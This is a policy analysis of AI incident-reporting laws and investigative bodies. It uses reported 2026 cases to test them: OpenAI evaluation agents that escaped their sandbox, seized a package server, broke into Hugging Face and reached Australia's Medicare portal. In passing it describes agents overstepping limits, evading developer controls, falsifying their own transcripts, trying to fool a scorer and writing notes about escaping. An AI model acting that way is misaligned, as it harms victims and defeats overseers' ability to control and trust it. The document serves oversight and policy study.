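| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four items | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
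| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Date, why it qualifies, short description | $1 million, then $3 million | Apparently 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authority, or the EU's AI Office if the provider also made the underlying model | A first report, which may be incomplete | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
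| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A "serious incident" with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office | Under the code: dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and causes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | CISA | What happened, its effects, the flaws used, what is known of the attacker | No fixed fine; courts can enforce | When CISA's final rule takes effect |
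| US securities rules (Form 8-K) | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days from deciding it is material | Investors and the public | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact | Depends on the case | December 2023 |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority; also the people affected if their risk is high | Type and size of the breach, likely consequences, remedies | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | May 2018 |

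All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer then has to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is uncertain because law firms describe it differently. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and many of its main duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028. The text of the Act fits the earlier date better, because it sets a 2028 start for the safety framework and the yearly audit but not for incident reports.

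*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies New York's shorter reporting deadline as one of the clearest differences from California. In all three states, any company that trains a frontier model must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. California's maximum fine is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so a company of that size is more likely to report to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

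None of the state duties applies to a contractor or government tester that did not train the model. Irregular knew in late July that models from four developers had broken into real systems, but SB 53 did not require it to report this. It could have reported voluntarily, because California accepts reports from members of the public. The state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from anyone else.

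### Whether the Hugging Face attack qualified

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July 2026. The others use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, so the answer for California also shows how they would treat a similar attack in 2027. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
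2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

Nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second, which involves a catastrophic risk, comes closer to applying. A catastrophic risk must involve a model doing one of three things, and OpenAI's agents did two of them. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the risk must also be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face's chief executive asked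 OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources after the attack. Even if that figure measured the damage, it would be a tenth of the property damage threshold.

The remaining possibility is deception. The agents hoped to fool an automatic scorer, and some falsified entries in their own transcripts. OpenAI could reply that the scorer they feared did not exist, that the false entries were small tests, and that the agents escaped by exploiting software flaws rather than by deceiving anyone. Each point is reasonable, but the law doesn't require the deception to succeed on a large scale. It does require the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. A regulator could fairly conclude that it did, because hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack that many of them recognised as unauthorised.

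OpenAI could not avoid the reporting duty merely because the attack began in an evaluation. The exception covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. It also would not matter that OpenAI never meant to release the research model, because SB 53 covers unreleased frontier models and the report form must include whether the incident involved internal use.

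The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thinks the state laws arguably did not require a report. A company's lawyers would probably advise the same. But the fourth category gives officials a serious argument that they did, and a cautious developer would have reported.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's definition does. Under that version, a reportable incident could include a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack meets that description, and no one would have to prove deception. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopted California's definition instead.

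Whether a model is already on the market matters more in Europe, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before then. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which was probably exempt. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to have been on the market already. OpenAI's duty to the AI Office may therefore have depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack.

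The attack would also have to meet the European definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Running code on 41 production servers might count as serious harm to property, and reading personal data might breach a protected right, but neither is certain. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out near misses. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, so its drafters clearly expected some attacks to qualify. But the code is voluntary and can't widen the definition in the Act.

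Some American officials turned to older laws. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from fifteen states, and argued when announcing it that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Alabama's investigation also rests on consumer protection law. These laws have no threshold of 50 casualties, but they also set no deadline for reporting an AI incident, so officials can use them only after learning of an incident some other way.

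### When the clock would have started

If the attack did qualify, the deadline depended on what OpenAI had to know to count as having discovered an incident. For each of four plausible discovery dates, the table applies California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will use.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
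| 26 May | A team had seen disallowed internet access and activity on the message board | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Agents in a cyber evaluation were using the package server to exchange messages and move around | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of that server | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

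These dates don't all belong to the same incident. Agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, so no reporting period for that attack could have started earlier. On this view, 20 July is the natural start date, and OpenAI could easily have met every deadline. It published its first statement on 21 July.

The earlier dates matter if the reportable incident was the agents' subversion of OpenAI's own controls. The case for 26 May is weak because the disallowed access could have looked like a configuration error. By 27 June the responders understood more, but they apparently did not think the activity was dangerous. The evidence was much stronger on 5 July, but they would still have needed to see deception and an increased catastrophic risk, not just a compromised server.

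Which of the last two dates applies could depend on the wording of each law. California counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", and OpenAI could say that it discovered a damaged server on 5 July and a critical safety incident on 20 July, if at all. Illinois counts from when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test alongside an actual determination. Under the reasonable-belief test, managers' failure to understand what their staff had found is a weaker excuse.

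None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts. Courts commonly treat what employees learn through their work as known to the company, which would favour 5 July or even 27 June as the start of the reporting period. But starting the period when any engineer sees an odd log entry would be unworkable. The laws would be clearer if the period started when an alert reached the people responsible for incident response.

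A 72-hour deadline starting on 5 July would have required OpenAI to report by 8 July, the day its agents got back online and three days before they ran commands at Hugging Face. The report would not have stopped the agents, because no state office has a duty to intervene, and such an office could hardly have understood the danger faster than OpenAI did. The deadline would have helped by requiring someone at OpenAI to write down what had happened and decide whether it was serious before the evaluations continued. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have put off that decision until 20 July, after the attack was over.

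### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI learned of the access in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened depending on the day, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. Under all the state laws, the reporting deadline runs only from discovery or reasonable belief, so a developer that searches its records slowly gets more time than one that searches them immediately. Anthropic found its first three break-ins within a day of starting to look. Requiring developers to search their records after a known incident might help victims more than shortening the deadline for reporting what they happen to find.

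The second part of the delay would have broken a 72-hour rule. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August, the deadline would have been 3 September, a week before the government heard. The notice would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

But these deadlines are hypothetical, because unauthorised access to a health portal is a critical safety incident only if it meets one of the four descriptions, and there is no public evidence of deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. Even if a report had been compulsory, it would have gone to an emergency office in California, with no requirement to name the victim or pass the warning on to Australia.

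Australia's own data breach rules would not have closed the disclosure gap. They require an organisation to assess a suspected breach within 30 days and to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. The duty falls on the organisation that holds the information, but a government department can't report access it hasn't noticed, and only the developer had the transcript.

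A duty to warn the victim would be simpler than a duty to report to a regulator. Unauthorised access alone would trigger it, so the developer would not have to decide whether the incident was catastrophic. Nor would the developer have to explain the cause before warning the victim. Most victims could start protecting themselves if they knew the date, the system the agent reached and the credentials it used.

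### What a state report would reveal

The Institute for Law & AI argues that even where the state laws apply, they require "only the scantest of information". The text of SB 53 supports this. A developer could comply by giving the date, a sentence on why the incident qualifies, a note that it involved internal use, and a description such as "agents left a test environment and entered another company's servers". It would not have to identify the victim or the model, say how many agents were involved, attach a transcript or explain the cause. If the developer learned more later, it could file an amended report but would not have to.

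California's emergency office must review the reports it receives, but the reporting provisions don't expressly let it demand more information. A short first report is sensible when nobody yet knows what happened. However, no second report is required, which is a weakness because early accounts can be wrong. Anthropic's explanation in July and the early accounts of the Hugging Face attack both needed correcting within weeks.

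New York could fix this without another law, because its new office may write rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident. If the office never uses that power, the criticism will apply to New York as well. Each large developer must also name a contact to receive the office's inquiries. Illinois requires a contact too, and from 2028 it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents it needs. It mainly checks whether the company followed its safety framework, which must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An audit could reveal that a company routinely dismisses alerts it should investigate, though perhaps not until a year later.

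A company that has signed the European code should update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved a serious incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the rule for high-risk systems, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the incident's causes.

The public would see almost nothing of the American reports, because all three states exempt them from public records requests. California's emergency office will publish yearly summaries from 1 January 2027, but these will be aggregated and anonymous. Outsiders therefore can't find out in December 2026 whether OpenAI filed a report about Hugging Face. If few developers have reported, the state will have to keep its summary vague to avoid identifying them.

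Other parts of SB 53 might give officials more information. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary should cover the risk that a model gets around oversight, so the events of July ought to affect what OpenAI writes. The law also protects employees who tell the Attorney General that their company has broken it, if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee could challenge a decision not to report, which nobody outside the company is in a position to do. Older California law still protects other employees, but they don't get the new law's special remedies.

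### Arguments against a wider duty

A lower threshold could produce more reports than officials can review. Sidhu and colleagues warn that monitoring systems already produce more alerts than people can easily check. Anthropic's filter for signs of internet access flagged about 2.3 million old transcripts for every incident that the search found, so a law that made such signs reportable would be useless. But requiring a report when an agent gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system would have produced roughly a dozen reports from the known cases of 2026. Lawmakers can therefore limit over-reporting by choosing the trigger carefully, without waiting for injuries or $1 billion in damage.

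Near misses are harder to define. Pustozerova and colleagues consider them a valuable source of learning, and OpenAI's message board was a near miss for most of May and June. But agents probe the limits of their sandboxes so often that requiring developers to report each attempt would again produce too many reports. Developers could send officials regular totals of minor cases and individually report any case in which an agent gained administrator control or reached the open internet without permission.

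The second objection is that reports may reveal weaknesses to attackers. The California Legislature gave this reason for keeping reports confidential, saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Some experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also worried about attacks on the reporting system itself. An office that held detailed reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target, especially if developers had to report more. These risks are a reason to separate the first warning from the technical details and to delay publication until the developer has fixed the flaw. They don't justify withholding information from the victim, who is already exposed.

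The most serious objection is that mandatory reporting could make companies less candid. If a report can lead to a lawsuit, a company may have its lawyers write it, and employees may stop putting their doubts in writing. OpenAI volunteered in August that a team had seen the message board in late May, and it might have been less open in a compulsory filing. CIRCIA addresses this by keeping companies' reports out of evidence in court. The state AI laws protect reports from public records requests but do not appear to protect them in lawsuits. Adding that protection would have few drawbacks, as long as it did not extend to the underlying records.

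Companies may word their reports more carefully when disclosure is required by law, but voluntary disclosure has not been reliably candid either, as OpenAI's first statement and Google's silence showed. With a legal duty, officials would at least learn about incidents that a company would prefer not to mention.

### Proposals for a federal rule

Developers that operate nationally will soon have to meet two different deadlines and report to at least three states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a national one. In the CSIS comparison, the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing. The US government's stated goal is a federal framework that overrides the state laws and reduces compliance costs.

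President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. By then it was facing questions from Congress and several states. A national rule would spare the company from reporting to each state separately, but could also be stricter than any state's requirements.

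None of this appears to have become binding by December 2026. No federal law seems to require an AI developer to report that its agent has broken into another organisation's systems, so the state laws are still the main American rules written for such incidents.

The states have prepared for a federal standard by allowing developers to follow it instead of state reporting requirements, if officials decide that it is at least roughly as strict. The standard can be guidance with no legal force of its own, but once a developer declares that it will follow the guidance, failing to do so violates state law.

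The three states set different conditions for accepting a federal standard in place of their own. New York requires a copy of every federal report at the same time as the federal authorities receive it. California does not, so it could lose its own source of information about incidents. Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. A federal rule without audits might therefore satisfy California and New York but leave Illinois's law in force, unless Congress overrode the state laws.

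## Official inquiries and proposals for an investigation body

Without a federal reporting law, American officials mostly learned of the break-ins from the news and then asked the companies for more information. A letter from a senator is a request, which a company may answer selectively or ignore. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and a court can punish a company that defies it. But companies can contest a subpoena they think is too broad, so the documents may take months to arrive.

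| Who asked | How | Binding? | What they wanted | Public result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Letter, 4 August | No, but risky to ignore | Preservation of OpenAI's records | None known |
| Representative Casar | Letter, 2 September | No | Logs and answers from Anthropic | Incomplete answers, by his account |
| Senator Hawley | Letter, 9 September | No | 16 answers and many documents from OpenAI by 1 October | A hearing; no reply seems to be public |
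| Senator Van Hollen | Request, 10 September | No | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies | A general statement from OpenAI |
| California's attorney general | Subpoena, about 30 September | Yes | Information on OpenAI's incidents and risks | OpenAI said it would provide information |
| Australian parliamentary committee | Hearing, 6 October | Apparently an invitation | Testimony | An apology and several admissions |
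| European Commission | Information requests, October | Exact form not public | Details from OpenAI and Anthropic | Both replied; no formal case yet |
| Federal Trade Commission | Civil investigative demands, 14 October | Yes | Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | None known |

### Letters and a hearing in Congress

Hawley's six-page letter asked OpenAI for a description of the test environment, the name of every model involved, a timeline with exact times, and the reasons for continuing the tests after the early warnings, according to MeriTalk. He also asked for source code, logs, staff communications and OpenAI's agreements with its outside auditors. The staff communications would be the most valuable, because the outside researchers had no remit to examine staff decisions. The agreements could show how OpenAI decided on the limits for those researchers. Hawley complained that they had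 "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it (quoted in Kapko (2026), *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

Hawley can't enforce any of this alone. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but their rules often require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member, and there is no public sign that his committee has issued one. Even if OpenAI answers voluntarily, lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime.

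So far, Hawley's inquiry has produced more questions than facts. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that he opened it in response to findings that OpenAI itself had published. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that the evidence for Hawley's charge of recklessness also comes from OpenAI.

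His subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day before the documents were due, so senators did not have them. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that METR's president, Chris Painter, warned that agents now do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail. He asked the government and the companies to publish more about incidents. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the harm their agents cause, as the makers of faulty products do. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

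Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI responded to both senators with a statement that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). Casar, a congressman, had already received only partial answers to his questions to a company.

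### Subpoenas and state investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has much stronger powers. It began investigating AI developers in the summer and sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) first reported this in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. These demands work like subpoenas and can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the FTC wants material on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and will send subpoenas to third parties later. Contractors such as Irregular could be among them. CBS News also says the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, which seems to be a mistake because these demands compel testimony to the FTC itself.

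The FTC's legal powers fit these incidents poorly. To win a case, it would normally have to show that a company deceived consumers, or caused or was likely to cause them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. A misleading promise about safety might meet that test more easily than a break-in at another company during an internal experiment. The FTC also keeps most of what it collects confidential and can close an investigation without publishing its findings.

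State attorneys general acted sooner. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fifteen states' letter of 4 August told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack, including an agent's notes to itself about escaping its controls. The letter is not a court order, but a company that deletes records after receiving such a letter will find it hard to persuade a judge that the deletion was innocent. The letter came 22 days after the last attack on Hugging Face, too late to save any records that OpenAI deletes within two or three weeks.

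California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena about two weeks before the FTC did. The subpoena covers cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The announcement names no law that OpenAI may have broken. The attorney general is the official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, so his investigation could settle whether that law required OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

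Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone beyond requesting evidence and applied for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The same article notes that a subpoena does not mean investigators have found a violation.

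No prosecutor seems to have announced a criminal investigation, although Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Prosecutors can use search warrants and grand jury subpoenas, which are harder to resist than anything in the table. But the main American hacking law generally requires intent to access a computer without permission, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had that intent. A prosecutor would more plausibly look for a later offence, such as destroying records or lying to investigators, but nothing public suggests that either happened.

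### What Australia's parliament learned

An Australian parliamentary committee made more new facts public than any of the American inquiries did, apparently without compelling anyone to attend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Kwon apologised for OpenAI's delay in reporting that an agent had got into the Medicare statistics portal. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said its staff had treated the matter as a technical one to raise with technical staff. Both reasons sound plausible, and neither implies bad faith. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that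 he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

According to the same article, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, far more than the handful of victims named in public. Some of these incidents were probably minor, but the figure shows how little outsiders could have worked out from the published cases.

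On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government released to Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages from the victim's side. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the documents show that OpenAI's security team had documented the portal incident by 12 August. That was 29 days before the email, so the warning would have missed even a 15-day deadline.

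The documents are embarrassing for the government too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before word reached the prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity and AI safety bodies. A rule requiring faster reporting would have helped less than it seems unless it also specified whom to tell.

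The inquiry could test OpenAI's account only against the evidence Australia held. The agent's transcript and any records of the staff discussions between 12 August and 10 September are in the United States, and an Australian committee would have trouble forcing a foreign company to produce them. The government is also reviewing whether the breach broke Australian law.

### The European requests

The European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI firms in all, and that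 some of its questions were about copyright.

It is unclear how binding these letters are. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision and has not disclosed which it used. The difference may matter little in practice, since the AI Act allows fines for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

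The Act also lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. None of the American inquiries has clearly claimed this power. In principle, it would allow the replays that METR's team could not run at OpenAI. But the Act's exemption for research before release probably covers the model that most of OpenAI's agents used. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. A Commission official has argued that it can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market. If the official is wrong, the Commission may lack access to the model it most needs to examine.

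Both companies have replied, and the Commission is assessing their answers. Formal investigations might open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission also asked whether the break-ins affected any EU-based organisation, and the answer may determine how strong its case is.

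### The case for a permanent investigator

The FTC is looking for harm to consumers, the Commission is looking for breaches of the AI Act, and Hawley is partly seeking support for a liability law. None of them is responsible for finding out why an agent attacked someone and publishing the answer.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian in early September for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine AI systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them at length. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. They would limit the new body to incidents that meet a clear trigger, protect some confidential information by law, and give one agency priority so that a company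 would not face several overlapping investigations.

An NTSB investigation of an aircraft accident goes roughly as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The operator must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or certain serious incidents. The law requires an investigation of civil aircraft accidents, so the NTSB doesn't need anyone's invitation.
2. **Preservation.** The operator must keep the wreckage, recorders and records until the NTSB takes them or releases them. People may move wreckage to rescue someone or to prevent further damage.
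3. **Parties.** The NTSB invites organisations whose staff or products were involved to supply technical experts. These parties often include the airline, the manufacturer and unions. The aviation regulator always takes part, while lawyers and insurers may not. The parties help establish the facts and can propose findings, but the NTSB does its own analysis.
4. **Facts.** The NTSB usually publishes a short preliminary report within about 30 days, and later opens a public file of the evidence.
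5. **Findings.** The five-member Board votes on the probable cause and makes safety recommendations in a public report, usually a year or two after a major accident. The recommendations are not binding.

The law bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report, including the Board's opinion about the cause, in a lawsuit for damages. Factual reports by the Board's investigators don't have the same protection. People who sue can also still collect their own evidence, so a company can't hide a maintenance record from them by giving it to the Board.

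In the Hugging Face case, these rules would have put the preservation duty in force by 20 July and produced a preliminary report by about 19 August, a week before OpenAI and the outside researchers published theirs. The party system would have been particularly useful in the Irregular cases, because Irregular, its customers and some of the victims could have examined the same network settings together instead of publishing separate accounts of whose mistake it was.

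### Why the Cyber Safety Review Board was weaker

Until January 2025, the nearest American equivalent for large cyber incidents was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined the Microsoft intrusion. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 and modeled it partly on the NTSB, but it lacked most of the features listed above, including any power to compel evidence. Its part-time members were senior officials and executives or experts from private companies. Nobody had to notify it of an incident, and it had no automatic duty to investigate one.

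The Cyber Safety Review Board's harsh report on Microsoft shows that voluntary cooperation can produce serious findings. But Microsoft had reasons to cooperate, because the American government was a victim of the intrusion under review and a very large customer. An AI developer whose agents had attacked a small foreign company might think it had less to lose by refusing.

The board's industry members understood the technology, but some worked for competitors of the companies that the board might examine. Such conflicts of interest would be even harder to avoid in AI, where a few developers employ many of the leading experts. The NTSB also relies on industry experts, but it keeps them out of the final decision.

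In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The new administration could disband the board without asking Congress because no Act of Congress had created it.

### The bills before Congress

Two bills would create a replacement. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in the autumn. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would have five members, subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings and recommendations, but no power to regulate. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, as at the NTSB.

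Markey's bill may not cover every case that prompted it. ExecutiveGov describes a board that could investigate major incidents on private systems, "particularly" those supporting critical infrastructure. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describes a board limited to hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, a limit that might exclude an attack on Hugging Face.

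Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open a review, would have no enforcement powers, and could not assign civil or criminal liability. The article mentions rules on access to information but no subpoena power. Without subpoena power, the board would have much the same weakness as its predecessor, though abolishing it would require Congress's agreement. AI agents would also be only part of its work, since *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects the proposal to a series of technology outages.

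Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would instead require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. It would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The bill grew out of a draft released on 4 June, before the break-ins became public, which may explain why it focuses on regular supervision. A verification organisation could check whether a developer follows its own plan, but that is a different task from reconstructing an attack.

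Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote the draft, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package might be ready for a vote in December. There is no sign that the bill had become law by early December.

Less is public about the AI Kill Switch Act. The Indian Express connects it with independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. A shutdown power would be useful during an attack, but officials would need to make sure that switching off a model didn't also delete it, because an investigator would want an unaltered saved copy.

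A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar would go much further by banning superintelligent AI, pausing advanced development, and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve new systems. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill also lacks the separation between investigator and regulator that allows the NTSB to criticise the aviation regulator's decisions. A department that had approved a model would have a reason to judge that approval leniently after an incident.

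### How well the aviation model fits AI

A plane crash is usually obvious, but an AI agent's break-in may go unnoticed by the victim. Services Australia did not discover its own breach, and neither did the first two victims that Anthropic reached. Even a board with strong powers would therefore investigate only the incidents that developers had found and reported, unless another law required developers to search for incidents and report them. Markey's bill has an investigator but, as described, only voluntary reporting of near misses, so Congress would need to combine parts of it with the compulsory reporting in the FRONTIER Act, which has no investigator.

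An investigation body could probably manage the number of incidents, even though OpenAI's list alone includes more than 100 organisations. The NTSB handles well over a thousand aviation cases a year by giving most of them a short investigation and reserving large teams for the worst. AI incidents should be easier to group, because many can share a cause. A single inquiry into Irregular's test environments could have covered at least four developers. Near misses are better suited to a separate, confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots, which Markey's proposal resembles.

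Expertise is a more serious obstacle. The people best able to interpret an agent's reasoning mostly work for AI developers, or for groups like METR that depend on developers for access. The NTSB has a similar shortage, so it borrows the manufacturer's engineers and supervises them closely, but that works only if the agency has enough specialists of its own to notice a misleading answer. An AI investigation body would also need its own computing power. The outside researchers at OpenAI relied on free credits from the company, and a public investigator that did the same would not be very independent.

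Aviation rules offer a workable compromise on secrecy. The NTSB may not release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish relevant parts of the transcripts. It can also disclose trade secrets to protect public safety, after giving the owner a chance to object. Under similar rules, an AI company could argue for a redaction but the investigating board would decide, which is an important difference from the inquiry at OpenAI.

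It will be harder to reconcile assigning blame with learning from incidents. The NTSB gets candid answers partly because its purpose is to prevent the next accident. Hawley wants developers to pay when their agents cause harm, and some of the questions about OpenAI are unavoidably about fault. The two aims can coexist to some extent, since airlines still face lawsuits after a crash, and federal prosecutors can take the lead if a crime seems likely to have caused it. But OpenAI's staff would be answering an AI board's questions while the FTC and several states were investigating the same decisions. They would still have a reason to stay quiet even if the board's conclusions couldn't be used in court.

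The aviation analogy may be weakest on speed. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a report that takes two years still helps the people flying it. But two years after the Hugging Face attack, the models involved will be long out of date. An AI board would have to publish useful findings within weeks and correct them later, as Anthropic did with its own diagnosis. The public would have to accept that early findings might be wrong.

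Aviation also has an international agreement that addresses the problem Australia faced. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was built or registered can send representatives. No similar agreement exists for AI. If one had, Australian investigators could have worked with an American counterpart that had the power to obtain OpenAI's records.

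### The argument for self-policing

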